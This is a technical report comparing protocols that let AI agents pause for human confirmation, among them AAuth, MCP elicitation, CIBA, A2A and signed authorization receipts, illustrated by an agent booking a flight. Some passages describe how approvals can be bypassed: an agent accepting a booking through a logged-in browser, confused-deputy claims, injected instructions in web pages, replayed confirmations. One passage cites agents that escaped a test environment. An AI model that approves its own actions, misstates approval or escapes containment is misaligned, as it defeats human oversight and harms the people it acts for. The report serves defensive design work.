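*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) treats a pending human decision as a normal state. Any server that uses AAuth may answer a request with "202 Accepted" and an address to check for the result, and every agent must be able to handle that reply. The server sets how many seconds the agent should wait between checks, with a default of five. An agent that checks too often must add five seconds to the interval. The final result distinguishes between requests that the person refused, requests that they opened and abandoned, and requests that timed out. Agent2Agent, the protocol for traffic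 between agents, has comparable waiting states for tasks.

The server can give the agent a web address and a short code to pass on to the traveller, or it can contact the traveller itself, for example by push notification or email, while the agent waits. Hardt considers direct contact stronger because it leaves no link for an attacker to misuse. The code has at least eight characters from a 32-character alphabet, which allows about a trillion combinations, and servers must stop accepting guesses after a few failures. Because the agent sees the code, Hardt forbids servers to treat the code alone as approval.

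In AAuth, each user chooses a "person server", a service that represents them to everyone else. This server can relay the airline's question if it has a better way to reach the traveller than the agent does. It also asks for the traveller's consent when the agent requests access to a service, and the traveller can question the agent during that step.

Suppose the traveller types "Why business class?" The person server sends the agent a message containing the question. The message can also include a time limit and a list of possible answers. In Hardt's example, the question is why the agent needs write access to a calendar, and the time limit is 120 seconds. The agent must reply in one of three ways.

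| Reply | What the agent sends | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A written explanation | "You mentioned wanting to sleep on the plane" |
| Change the request | A new request token from the service, with an optional reason | A request for access to coach bookings only |
| Withdraw | A deletion of the pending request | The agent gives up, and the person server tells the traveller |

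A changed request must concern the same service, person and agent, so the agent can't use the conversation to switch to another service, such as a different airline. Person servers must limit the number of rounds, and Hardt recommends a limit of five.

This could catch the flight error more reliably than a bare yes or no, because the agent's explanation would show the traveller which remark it had misread. It could also backfire, because the agent might write a convincing defence of its mistake. To address this, Hardt says the person server must visibly separate what the airline states about the request from what the agent claims, and must label the claims as the agent's. Where the airline has described the operation, the person server may not decide on the agent's words alone.

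A traveller's approval at the person server can cover much more than one booking. It usually grants a scope, meaning a category of access, and the resulting token can last up to an hour. If the traveller has approved a longer task, the person server should store earlier consents and not ask again about the same service and scope. A traveller who has agreed to "book flights" might never be shown which cabin is being booked. To avoid this, the airline can send the traveller to its own page for each purchase. A companion draft covers permission for single calls.

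### The five designs compared

The table applies each design to the flight booking.

| Design | Who starts the question | Does it pass through the agent? | Who writes the text | What the answer covers | How long it may wait | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHEQ | The airline | The addresses do, but the details and the answer don't | The airline | One described action | No limit in the first version | Draft, expired April 2026 |
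| RFC 9470 | The airline, by refusing the request | The demand for a login does, but the login doesn't | The authorisation server, which need not mention the booking | The login, and so any request the new token allows | The airline holds nothing, and the agent tries again after the login | IETF standard, 2023 |
| CIBA | The airline or the agent, whichever is the client | Only if the agent is the client | The login service, with a short message from the client | The login and the access requested | Until the expiry time set by the login service | Final OpenID specification, 2021 |
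| MCP elicitation | The airline | In form mode, question and answer both do; in URL mode, only the address and the consent to open it | The airline, though the client displays the form | Whatever the form or page describes | No fixed limit, but the data block should expire soon | Published specification, July 2026 |
| AAuth | The airline or the person server | An address and a code do, or nothing if the server contacts the traveller directly | The airline and the agent, with separate labels | A scope of access, or one step on the airline's own page | Until the server reports that time has run out | Active draft, expires 29 March 2027 |

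CHEQ and MCP's URL mode come closest to what the airline needs, because the airline writes the description and the traveller's answer doesn't pass through the agent. CIBA works better when the traveller is away from the screen, provided the airline starts the request. RFC 9470 addresses a different risk and works best when added to one of the others.

### Why an opened page isn't a confirmation

In MCP's URL mode, "accept" means the traveller agreed to open a page. The client can send it while the traveller is still reading, so an airline that sells the ticket on receiving "accept" could sell it before the traveller has answered. Agent Client Protocol (2026), a separate protocol that connects coding agents to editors, adopted the same two modes in July 2026, and its documentation limits "accept" in the same way. AAuth has a status, "interacting", for a person who has arrived at the page but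 not finished. When a person server relays the airline's question, the server reports only whether it reached the traveller, and the agent has to get the outcome from the airline.

The airline therefore needs its own record of the answer. In URL mode, the data block can't hold the answer, because the airline creates the block before the traveller answers and the client returns it unchanged, but the block can contain a reference to the record. When the agent sends the booking again, the airline looks up the answer and either completes the sale or replies that it's still waiting. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that the specification lets a server return a block with no question attached and leave the client to try again later.

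The November 2025 version of MCP included a notice telling the client that the traveller had finished with the page. According to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026), the July version removed this notice, and clients now find out by repeating the request. The Agent Client Protocol has kept a similar notice as an option. Either approach works for the agent, but neither gives the airline any new evidence.

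The airline also has to check who answered. The Model Context Protocol specification describes an attack in which a malicious user of an honest service starts to connect an outside account, such as a file store, but sends the resulting link to another customer instead of opening it. The victim logs in, thinking the request is their own, and the service attaches the victim's account to the attacker's session. An attacker could try something similar with the airline by requesting a ticket and getting the traveller to confirm and pay for it.

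To prevent this, the server must verify that the person who opens the page is the one whose agent made the request. The airline can compare the account logged in to the browser with the user named in the agent's access token. It can't rely on a name the client supplies, because that name could be false.

The airline must treat the returned block as something an attacker may have altered. If the block affects a decision about access or a sale, the airline must protect it, for example with a keyed checksum that only the airline can compute, and reject it if the check fails. Model Context Protocol also recommends that the protected block include the authenticated user, a short expiry time, and a fingerprint of the original request. If the traveller confirms a coach ticket and the agent returns the block with a request for business class, the fingerprints don't match and the airline rejects the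 request. Signatures over the exact action also tie a confirmation to a specific request.

These checks don't stop an agent from using a valid block twice, which could easily happen by accident. Suppose the airline sells the ticket, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives. Under the July rules in the Model Context Protocol change list, a client that loses a reply must resend the request as a new one. The second request has the right user, the right flight and an unexpired block, so it passes every check so far, and the traveller gets two tickets. The specification leaves the server to enforce single use where it matters. An airline must therefore record which confirmations it has used, even though the July design lets servers avoid storing anything between requests.

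Approval from the correct account doesn't prove that a person pressed the button. If the traveller's browser is already logged in to the airline's site, an agent using that browser may open the page and accept the booking itself. MCP's rules on how clients open pages would prevent this, but only in software that follows them. Requiring a fingerprint to log in, or a response to a prompt on a separate phone, would make it harder. For an expensive ticket, the airline could use RFC 9470 or CIBA to establish that the traveller is present, and its own page to show what they are approving.

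### Which designs are in use

Working software exists for both CIBA and MCP elicitation. Keycloak, an open-source login server, supports CIBA, and the OpenID Foundation certifies products for a version aimed at financial services. MCP's official software kits document the July 2026 pattern for at least two programming languages. The Python documentation, *Multi-round-trip requests*, lists a confirmation among the things a tool may need from its user. The example in the Ruby documentation, *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, asks only for the user's name. With these kits, an airline's developers could add a question without writing the protocol code themselves. The kits aren't evidence of how many services ask anything, or of how many questions concern purchases rather than missing details.

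The evidence for RFC 9470 is indirect. Banks' extra logins show that the practice works on a large scale, but they predate the standard, and a bank can ask for another login without using its error code.

The evidence for CHEQ and AAuth consists of the drafts themselves. Hardt published revision 11 of AAuth on 25 September 2026. It remains an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted. He designed it for gradual adoption, so a service that doesn't recognise an agent's AAuth signature can ignore it and use its existing login system. That makes it easier to start, but an airline gains little from the more elaborate features until enough agents support them.

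The July version of MCP no longer supports the old way of sending questions, so an airline that wants to send questions to both older and newer agents has to maintain two methods for now. URL mode, the safer choice for a purchase, has been part of the protocol only since November 2025, and its design may still change, according to the specification.

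## Requests that pass through several agents

So far, the agent that called the airline also talked to the traveller. The traveller's assistant might instead hire a booking agent run by a travel company, which then sends the request to the airline's agent. The airline's agent needs a human to confirm the business-class seat, but the caller is a program acting for another program. The airline may have a contract with the travel company but no record of the traveller's assistant.

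### How Agent2Agent passes the question back

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, has a procedure for this. The agent that makes a request is the client, and the agent that does the work is the server, so the booking agent is a server to the assistant and a client of the airline's agent. A server tracks its work as a "task", and two of the possible task states pause the work.

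"Input required" means the server needs more information. In an example from the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client sends "Book me a flight", the server asks where from and where to, and the client replies "From San Francisco to New York". The reply is an ordinary message, and a client that already has the answer can send it without asking anyone.

"Authorisation required" means that the server needs permission for a step, such as an access token or a human's approval before a destructive action. For the business-class seat, it would work like this:

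1. The assistant asks the booking agent for a flight to Madrid, and the booking agent opens a task. The booking agent asks the airline's agent for a seat, and the airline's agent opens a task of its own.
2. The airline's agent finds that the seat needs a human's approval. It changes its task to "authorisation required" and attaches a message explaining what it needs.
3. The booking agent can't give that approval, so it changes its own task to "authorisation required" and explains the request to the assistant. In a longer chain, every agent would repeat this step.
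4. The assistant shows the question to the traveller.
5. If the traveller wants coach, the assistant sends the correction back down the chain, because a paused agent should still accept messages that correct or reject its request. If the traveller agrees to business class, the approval should go straight to the airline's agent over a secure channel, such as a page on the airline's website.
6. The airline's agent sells the ticket and completes its task, and then the booking agent completes its own.

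Sending the approval directly keeps it away from the agents in between. Companies can agree to pass approvals through the chain instead, but this exposes the approvals to every agent in it. In that case, the specification recommends encrypting the approval and tying it to the agent that asked for it.

When the traveller's approval is delivered directly to the airline's agent, that agent may continue as soon as it has the approval, without waiting for a message from its client, the booking agent. A booking agent that isn't following the task might treat the request as unanswered and buy a seat from another airline, leaving the traveller with two tickets. To avoid this, the booking agent should subscribe to updates, register an address for notifications or keep checking the task.

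The wording of the question can also change as agents pass it along. The booking agent has to write its own explanation of what approval it needs. If it shortens "business class, $1,200" to "flight to Madrid", the traveller won't learn about the cabin unless the airline's own page shows it.

The procedure also does not guarantee that a human answers, because a client may ask another human, agent or service for the approval. An airline that requires a person's approval therefore has to check for itself that a person gave it.

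The pause already existed in version 0.2.1 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* as an "auth-required" state, but it covered missing login credentials, which the client obtained and sent in a later message. The current version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an article from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents. Version 1.0 lists human approval as one of the state's uses and makes direct delivery the default.

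### What the traveller's yes covers

Suppose the traveller approves the seat, but it sells out a minute later. Version 1.0 of the specification has no rule on whether the airline's agent can use the same approval for a seat on the next flight. The working draft adds section 7.6.4, which AGNTCY quotes. Under that section, A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, what form it takes, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws it.

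The draft forbids an agent from treating the pause itself as permission or assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task. The airline's agent would therefore have to ask again about the next flight, unless its developers, the issuer of the approval or an A2A extension had set a broader rule.

A2A requests also have no field that names the operation. The airline's agent has to work out from free text that its client wants business class before it can apply a rule such as "ask before selling business class". AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation in a fixed format. It also sketches an approval that would identify the user, the agents in the chain, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. AGNTCY's own software doesn't issue such approvals yet. The project has an interest in pointing out a gap that its software could fill, but the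 draft text supports its account.

The *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (a2aproject, 2026) is an experimental add-on that uses digital credentials for approvals during a task. Its developers warn that it may change in ways that break existing software.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts the A2A project, reported in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026. The figure doesn't show how many of them use the authorisation state. As Zhu and Cai point out, a specification isn't evidence that anyone's software complies with it.

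### Finding the right approver

At least four people could answer the airline's question, and each can settle only part of it.

| Possible approver | Can settle | Can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller, who holds the account | Whether they want business class | Whether an employer will pay for it |
| The employer's travel manager | Whether the company will pay | Whether the traveller wants this flight |
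| The travel company that operates the booking agent | Whether the agent may use the company's credit with the airline | Whether anyone wants the ticket |
| A colleague on the same booking | Whether the airline may move the colleague's seat | Whether the new fare is acceptable |

A2A sends the question back to whoever made the request, so it tends to reach the traveller, who can choose the cabin but can't approve spending the employer's money. The question may also stop before it reaches the traveller. A client may get the approval from another human, so the booking agent could ask an employee of the travel company, who might approve the seat to keep the queue moving. The airline would then have approval from a human who had no right to give it.

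One remedy is for the airline to state what kind of authority it needs as well as what it wants to do. A statement such as "This fare needs approval from someone who can commit Acme's travel budget" would let each agent in the chain judge whether it can reach such a person. A2A has no standard field for this, so the statement would have to go in the free text or an extension. The airline would also have to check the answer, perhaps against a list of travel managers that Acme supplies. AAuth's person server, Hardt's service for representing a user, would help the airline reach the traveller but wouldn't by itself identify the manager.

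The colleague is harder to reach through the chain, because the assistant and the booking agent may have no contact with them. The airline has the colleague's details in the booking and can ask them directly. If the colleague refuses and the traveller insists, the airline needs a rule for whose answer prevails.

An approver who is contacted directly loses context. In an example from AGNTCY, an engineer asks one agent to find out why a shop's checkout is slow and to fix it if that is safe. A second agent then proposes restarting the payment service. A question sent back through the first agent can show the engineer both the original instruction and the proposed restart, and AGNTCY argues that the engineer needs both to judge the request. A notification from AGNTCY's current approval system, however, shows only the calling agent, the receiving agent and the tool. Likewise, a travel manager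 who sees only a request for a $1,200 seat cannot tell that the traveller asked for coach.

### Why "my user agreed" is weak evidence

The booking agent could tell the airline that its user has agreed, rather than pause for confirmation. If the airline accepts that statement, it risks what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program with permission to do something does it for someone who lacks that permission.

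Suppose a booking agent can charge tickets to the accounts of 200 corporate customers, including Acme. A stranger's assistant asks it for a business-class seat on Acme's account and says that Acme has approved. If the booking agent accepts this claim, it sends the request to the airline with its own credentials, which are valid, and the airline sells the ticket. This can happen even though the stranger has no access to Acme's account and nobody has stolen a password. If the airline asked the booking agent whether Acme had approved, it would get the same wrong answer, so it needs to confirm with Acme directly.

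The statement can also be honest but wrong, as in the original booking mistake, or out of date because the traveller agreed to an earlier offer at a lower price. Hidden instructions in a document or web page can also change what an agent does, a danger that *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes for agents that read outside content. A travel company that earns commission on each sale has a further reason not to check the statement carefully. If the booking agent signs its statement, the airline can prove that the agent made it, but not that it's true.

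The airline can still use some of its caller's unproven claims. AGNTCY suggests that, for the operations callers would declare under its proposed extension, a caller's claim may reduce what the caller can do but never increase it. The same rule would work here. The airline's agent can accept "my user wants coach only" without proof, because a false claim would at worst lose a sale, but it shouldn't accept "my user approves business class" without proof.

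Ibrahim and Li apply a similar rule to delegation. Each agent may pass on no more authority than it received, a property known as attenuation. If the traveller gives the assistant a limit of $600, the assistant can give the booking agent $600 or less, and a request for a $1,200 seat fails no matter what anyone claims. This protects the traveller only if the airline checks the limits at every step back to the traveller. If it checks only the booking agent's own credentials, which cover every customer, it won't apply the $600 limit.

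### One question or several

A trip can involve several chains at once. Suppose the airline, a hotel and a car rental company each send the traveller a separate question, and the traveller has a 70% chance of answering each one in time. If the three chances are independent and the traveller approves whatever they answer, the chance that all three confirmations succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. With a single combined question, the chance would be 70%. To reach 70% with separate questions, the traveller would need about an 89% chance of answering each one in time.

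The failures can also leave the traveller worse off than having no trip. If each company sells as soon as it gets its own yes, the traveller has a 63% chance of ending up with only one or two of the three bookings, such as a hotel room in Madrid and no flight. The companies could hold the bookings until all the answers arrive, but holds on fares and rooms don't last long.

Independence is a strong assumption. It may be roughly right if the questions arrive hours apart, when the traveller is at lunch for one and in a meeting for another. If all three arrive while the traveller is asleep, none will be answered. If the traveller always answers either all the questions or none, separate questions also succeed 70% of the time.

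Combining confirmation questions makes each one less clear. When an agent asks a traveller to approve a flight, hotel and car together, the traveller is more likely to miss the flight's cabin class among the hotel's cancellation terms and the car's insurance. A traveller who wants the flight and the hotel but not the car may have to reject all three.

To compare these effects with invented figures, suppose the trip is worth $60 more to the traveller than it costs, but 2% of trips contain an error that would cost $400. The traveller notices the error 60% of the time when the questions are separate and 40% of the time when they are combined. The trip goes ahead only if the traveller confirms every part. With separate, independent questions, the chance of that is 0.343, so the average benefit is 0.343 × (0.98 × $60 − 0.02 × 0.4 × $400), or about $19.

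| When the traveller is available | Separate questions | One combined question |
|---|---|---|
| Independently for each question | $19 | $38 |
| For all the questions or none | $39 | $38 |

In this example, combining the questions doubles the benefit if they would have arrived at different times, and slightly reduces it if they would have arrived together. Asking separately compares better as the cost of an error rises. In the independent case, the two methods are equally beneficial when an error costs about $3,700.

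Questions that arise hours apart are also the hardest to combine, because the later ones may depend on earlier results. The assistant can't show the price of a hotel it hasn't chosen yet. The Internet-Draft *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes that an agent gather the permissions it needs for a whole job and request them in one step. This reduces interruptions, but, as with AAuth's scopes, the user approves categories of access rather than a particular room. An agent that receives all the permissions at the start can also use the hotel permission while it is still looking for flights.

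A better compromise might be a single page with a separate yes or no for each booking. The traveller would need to be available only once and could still refuse the car. The agents would then have to handle partial approval, for example by not booking the hotel if the traveller rejects the flight.

Confirmation requests are easier to combine when several agents ask about the same action. For a flight booking, the assistant may require approval for anything over $1,000, the booking agent for non-refundable fares, and the airline for business class. One question that lists the price, refund terms and cabin could satisfy all three, provided each company can check the answer for itself.

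### Withdrawing permission from agents already at work

Suppose the traveller approves the seat at 10:00 and changes their mind at 10:02, before the airline has sold the ticket. A2A's "cancel task" request covers only one task, so the assistant has to send one to the booking agent, which then has to send its own to the airline's agent. Either request can fail, because the task may already be complete or may have reached a stage that doesn't allow cancellation. If the booking agent is offline or doesn't pass the request on, the airline's agent can go ahead with an approval that still looks valid.

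The traveller therefore needs a way to cancel the permission as well as the task. Access tokens make this difficult because, as Ibrahim and Li note, a token's contents are fixed once it is issued. An airline that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a token with an hour left for another hour, even if the traveller has cancelled the permission.

In Ibrahim and Li's design, the receiving system checks every action against a current record of who has delegated what to whom. Once the traveller's delegation to the assistant disappears from the record, every agent that depended on it loses its authority, including agents the traveller has never heard of. Ibrahim and Li give formal proofs for the design and measure how much it slows permission checks on large artificial datasets. Those tests don't show how it would work across companies that keep separate records, and an airline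 would need a reason to consult a record that someone else maintains.

A withdrawal can be slower to take effect when it passes from agent to agent. Suppose three agents in a chain each check for withdrawals every five minutes. A withdrawal can take up to 15 minutes to reach the last agent if each checks only with the one before it, but no more than five if all three check the traveller's record directly. The Internet-Draft *AAP* (2026) proposes that organisations pass withdrawals to one another within a fixed maximum time. The traveller would then know how long the old permission might last, but the airline should still check immediately before selling a non-refundable ticket.

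Short expiry times are a useful backup because they work even when an agent is unreachable. They also cause more repeated questions, since a five-minute permission may expire before the booking agent has finished comparing flights.

A long pause raises a similar problem. Zhu and Cai distinguish between an agent's ability to resume a task from its record and its continuing authority to act. If the booking agent resumes a task the next morning, it still has the flight details, but the traveller may have withdrawn permission overnight, so the agent has to check again before it acts.

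If the airline has already issued the ticket by 10:02, withdrawal can't undo the sale, and the traveller needs a refund. The reply to the traveller should make clear whether the withdrawal arrived in time. A reply such as "Your request has been received" could leave them believing they have no ticket when the sale has gone through.

### When the agents belong to different companies

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, sort groups of agents by how much governance they have in common. They describe three levels, which make a large difference to a withdrawal:

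- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. If the airline ran the whole chain, it could stop all the agents itself.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules. The travel company can't stop the airline's agent, but their agreement could require each side to act on a withdrawal within five minutes.
- In open environments, no central authority governs the agents. The traveller has to rely on expiry times and on whatever checks the airline chooses to make.

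The framework's main claim is that controls move further out of the deploying organisation's reach at each level. This follows largely from how Reid and colleagues define the levels, and it's convincing without a collection of incidents. It doesn't show how often an approval reaches the wrong person or a withdrawal arrives too late. Reid and colleagues selected their risks based on current evidence, but they acknowledge gaps in the research on how these systems fail.

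Other parts of the framework rest more directly on evidence. Reid and colleagues consulted ten people about industry practice. Their account of rapid progress in agents draws on measurements of how long a task agents can complete, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Those measurements come mainly from software engineering, which Reid and colleagues describe as something of an exception because programs can check the results.

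AGNTCY cites a real case in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and reached the AI company Hugging Face's systems. AGNTCY blames permissions that belong to an agent rather than to a task. But the agents escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and narrower permissions might not have prevented that. The case is better evidence for containing agents than for any particular way of passing approvals between them.

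The framework is also less useful to the traveller than to the two companies. Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and they treat consumers' agents mainly as part of the environment. A contract between the airline and the travel company could set a deadline for withdrawals, but the traveller's assistant may not be a party to it.

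## Tying a confirmation to one exact action

An airline that receives only the word "approved" has to guess which ticket the traveller meant, who approved it, and how long the approval is valid. European payment law has addressed a narrower version of this problem since 2019 with a rule called dynamic linking.

### The European rule

When a customer makes an online payment with strong authentication, the process generates a code that the payment firm checks. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation, the code must be specific to the amount and payee that the firm shows the customer. Changing either one invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the firm may accept each code only once, and codes must be impossible to forge or work out from earlier ones. The firm can choose the technology, such as one-time passwords or digital signatures.

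Suppose a traveller approves a payment of EUR 480 to the airline. If malware then raises the amount to EUR 1,200, or redirects the EUR 480 to another company, the code no longer works.

A code tied only to an amount and a payee would still be valid for a ticket on the wrong Friday if the airline and price were the same. The rule for batches of payments is looser, because the code has to match the total and the list of payees but not each payee's share. Read literally, the rule would let the code stay valid if a traveller approved EUR 500 for a hotel and EUR 300 for a car and the two amounts were then swapped. Neither article specifies how long a code lasts.

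### From a booking to a signature

Schrock's draft on authorization receipts applies the same idea to any action an agent proposes. The example below shows roughly how it would work for the flight, with invented details and simpler field names than the draft's.

1. The confirmation service writes the booking as a record in a fixed form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no extra spaces. The line breaks below are only for readability.

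```
{"action":"book_flight","cabin":"coach","currency":"USD",
"date":"2026-11-20","fare":"480.00","flight":"XY214",
"initiator":"travel-agent-7","passenger":"traveller-4481",
"policy":"flights-over-100-v3","refundable":"no",
"requested_at":"2026-10-30T10:00:00Z","route":"EWR-MAD"}
```

2. The service computes the record's hash, a short fingerprint that anyone with the same record can recompute. Changing "coach" to "business" produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second record with the same one. The fixed form matters because even a change from "480.00" to "480" alters the result.
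3. The traveller's phone builds a plain description from that record: "Coach, flight XY214, Newark to Madrid, Friday 20 November, $480, non-refundable". It doesn't use the agent's summary.
4. The service puts the fingerprint into a second record, along with a one-time random number, an expiry time and the other details in the table below. If the traveller agrees, the phone signs this second record with a key that only the traveller can use.
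5. The airline computes the fingerprint of the booking it is about to make. It goes ahead only if this matches the fingerprint the traveller signed and the rest of the signed record also passes its checks.
6. The airline marks the confirmation as used in a way that prevents two simultaneous requests from both succeeding.

Each field in the second record prevents a different misuse.

| Field | In the flight booking | What could happen without it |
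|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the action | The fingerprint of the coach booking | A yes to coach releases a business-class ticket |
| Fingerprint of the rule | Version 3 of "ask about flights over $100" | An answer given under an old rule satisfies a stricter new one |
| Initiator | The travel program | The airline can't tell whether the agent approved its own request |
| Approver | The traveller | Somebody else's signature counts |
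| Audience | The airline's web address | A different company accepts the confirmation |
| Attempt number | A random number from the airline | Signatures from separate attempts add up to one approval |
| One-time number | A random number for this signature | An old signature passes for a new one |
| Issue and expiry times | 10:00 and 10:15 | The yes stays valid indefinitely |

The airline must also decide what to do when it can't complete a check. If the list of withdrawn keys is unavailable, for example, the result under Schrock's draft is "indeterminate", which the airline must not treat as a pass. This may delay the traveller, but it prevents an attacker from getting a ticket by taking the list offline.

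The protection this gives the traveller depends on which system checks the confirmation. Schrock considers it strongest when the system that carries out the action checks the confirmation itself, as the airline's booking system does here. A separate layer between the agent and its airline credentials can also stop the agent's mistakes, but anyone who controls that layer's code can bypass it. Some deployments only keep the receipts for auditors, which provides good evidence of a wrong booking but doesn't stop it.

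### Choosing what goes in the record

A signature protects only the details in the signed record. CHEQ's sample record omits the cabin class, so a signature on it would be valid for either a coach or a business-class ticket at the same price.

Including too much causes the opposite problem. If the record lists seat 14A and someone else takes that seat while the traveller is reading, the airline has to ask again about 14C. In the opinion article *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky argues that an approval should lapse when the terms change materially. In his example, an employee approves a machinery purchase, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and delivery address. Those changes are clearly material, but a fingerprint can't distinguish them from a new seat number. Whoever chooses the fields has to decide in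 advance which changes are material.

One solution is to leave out the seat number and let the airline assign any coach seat. Another is to put a limit in the record, such as "fare: at most $500", and have the airline check the final fare against it. Similarly, when a payer doesn't yet know the final amount, the European regulation ties the code to the maximum the payer has accepted. *What proof of human presence must mean*, an article by ApexTransform founder Gervais, proposes the sensible test of changing the action after a valid confirmation and checking whether the system rejects every change that the confirmation didn't explicitly allow. Even if a limit passes this test, it should also appear on the screen, or the traveller will think they agreed to $480.

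The record's format can also create loopholes. Suppose a record contains the field "cabin" twice, once as coach and once as business. Some programs read the first value and others the last, so the phone could display coach while the airline sells business class, even though both read a record with the same fingerprint. Schrock's draft requires software to reject records with repeated fields.

Protecting privacy can also make it harder to show approvers what they are approving. In the draft's wire-transfer example, the record contains a hash computed from the destination account number instead of the number itself. This keeps the number out of a document that may circulate for years, but a screen built from the record alone can't show the approver where the money is going. The approver's device would have to receive the number separately and check that it produces the same hash.

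### Who controls the screen

Schrock describes the gravest risk in the protocol as an approver signing one action while believing it to be another. The signature covers the record, but it can't show what appeared on the screen. The draft has three safeguards, which become stricter as the stakes rise:

- The signing software must always build the description from the exact record it fingerprints.
- For high-value actions, the organisation registers the layout of the screen as part of its rule. The signature then covers the layout as well, so nobody can quietly drop the cabin from the display.
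- Above a threshold that the organisation sets, the main details must also appear on a second screen that the confirmation service doesn't control. The airline might send the fare and cabin to the traveller's phone itself.

Some evidence suggests that the source of the text shown to an approver matters. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested fifteen language models, but no people, as approvers. The models refused 30% of bad requests when they saw the agent's own description and 98% when they saw a display built from the actual request.

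Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), takes a similar approach to online payments. As Gervais describes it, the browser shows the payment details, and the party relying on the confirmation, such as a bank, checks that the signed details match the transaction it expects. The specification covers the case of a dishonest merchant that gives the browser one amount and the bank another. If the customer signs for $480 and the bank has a request for $1,200, the bank can see the mismatch. This requires trusting the browser, which is a weaker assumption than trusting the merchant.

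Schrock's draft also lets trusted display software attest to the text it produced. The airline can then check that this text matches the signed action, but it can't check whether the text reached the screen or whether the traveller understood it.

### Keeping the agent out of the approver's seat

Schrock's rule that an agent may propose an action but never approve it relies on comparing the names in the record, so it fails if the agent can sign under the traveller's name. Schrock therefore recommends generating and keeping the signing key on the traveller's phone or security key, and requiring a fingerprint, face scan or PIN for each signature. Where this is impractical, a key in ordinary software is acceptable, but the receipt must note the lower assurance. In some older systems, the confirmation service holds the key and signs for people after they log in. Receipts from those systems must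 carry a label, because the service could have signed without the person's approval.

Someone also has to keep the list of which key belongs to whom. A confirmation service that controlled the list could add its own key under the travel manager's name and approve any action without forging a signature. The draft requires the employer to sign the list. If the service runs the list on the employer's behalf, an administrator at the employer or a group of existing approvers must vouch for each new entry.

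A travel manager can still defeat the rule's purpose by telling an agent to book the manager's own holiday. The agent is the initiator and the manager is the approver, so the names differ and the check passes. To prevent this, an employer needs another rule about who benefits from the booking. Requiring a second approver would help, but Schrock acknowledges that it doesn't stop two people from colluding, one person from enrolling under two names, or someone from forcing an approver to sign. The signatures only make it easier to find out who was involved.

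When an action needs two approvers, the attempt number also stops an agent from combining signatures from different attempts. Suppose an agent requests approval for a wire transfer at 10:00, and only Ann signs. The agent starts a new attempt at 10:05 with the same record, and only Carol signs. Neither attempt got two signatures, but without the number, the agent could present Ann's and Carol's together and claim that both approved. In the August version of the draft, every signature must include a random number that identifies the attempt. The bank or another party it trusts must issue the number, because an agent that chose it could use the same one twice.

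### Once, and until when

In July, Schrock claimed that the protocol would let an authorisation be used at most once "globally". The August version limits this claim to systems that share a record of used authorisations. The narrower claim is correct. If an airline's American and European booking systems kept separate records, each could accept the same signed authorisation and sell a ticket, because the signature would be valid in both.

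A single-use rule also has to allow for an agent that repeats its request because the airline's reply was lost. A system that rejected every repeat would return an error, and the agent might then try to buy the seat elsewhere. Schrock's draft lets an authorisation server answer a repeated request with the original result. An airline that did the same could resend the traveller's existing ticket instead of selling another.

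A refusal is also final. The approver's device signs it just as it signs an approval, and nobody can change it to an approval later. To ask again, the agent has to start a new attempt, so repeated requests leave a record.

In the draft's wire-transfer example, the approver's signature and the transfer must both happen within 15 minutes, so an early signature can't authorise a late payment. Tsipursky suggests five minutes for a narrowly defined action, but neither source offers evidence for a particular number. It would make sense for the flight confirmation to expire when the airline stops holding the fare. A longer period is less dangerous if the record fixes the fare and the cabin, because the worst outcome is then a ticket that the traveller accepted but no longer wants.

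Companies should also avoid using the same "approved" label for a fresh confirmation and a standing permission. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes separate signed records for the two. The user first signs a list of permitted operations and the period in which the agent may perform them. An action outside the list needs a "micro-receipt", which covers that action alone and refers to the original permission. In a dispute over the business-class ticket, a micro-receipt would show that the traveller's key had signed for that ticket, while a standing permission would show only that the ticket fell within limits the traveller had set earlier.

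A signed confirmation can also last longer than the key used to sign it. Under Schrock's draft, a completed receipt includes proof that it was entered in a signed log, so an auditor can check it years later without contacting the airline. That check shows that the confirmation was valid when the airline acted on it, but not that the key is still valid. A thief who steals the key next year could sign a false confirmation and give it this year's date. To tell a genuine confirmation from a backdated one, the auditor needs independent evidence of timing, such as a log entry that a third party saw before the theft.

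### How far the receipts have been tested

Schrock used a computer to check mathematical models of the protocol for attacks. In one model, this showed that an initiator can't approve its own action and that a confirmation can't be used twice. Removing the single-use rule allowed a replay attack, which suggests that the rule is necessary. But the models assume perfect signatures and don't cover what people see on their screens or whether an airline has installed the protocol's checks correctly.

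The software evidence is weaker. Three programs in different languages give the same results on the published test cases, but all three come from the same code repository. A separately written program passed 164 test cases in July 2026, before more were added. The airline most needs the procedure for checking a confirmation before acting on it, but that procedure dates from August and has one implementation, and its 27 test cases come from the same repository. None of these tests shows how the draft would perform in a working airline or bank. The IETF's record for Schrock's August revision still lists the draft as an individual submission.

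### Touch, identity, life and agreement

Products that advertise "human approval" may not establish that a person approved the exact action. According to Tsipursky, Oracle's plans of 28 October would let companies require an authorised employee to pass a biometric check before an agent performs a sensitive operation. A face match could show that the right employee was involved, but the company would still need to know what the employee had agreed to. Gervais distinguishes several claims that such products tend to combine. The table applies these claims to the flight booking.

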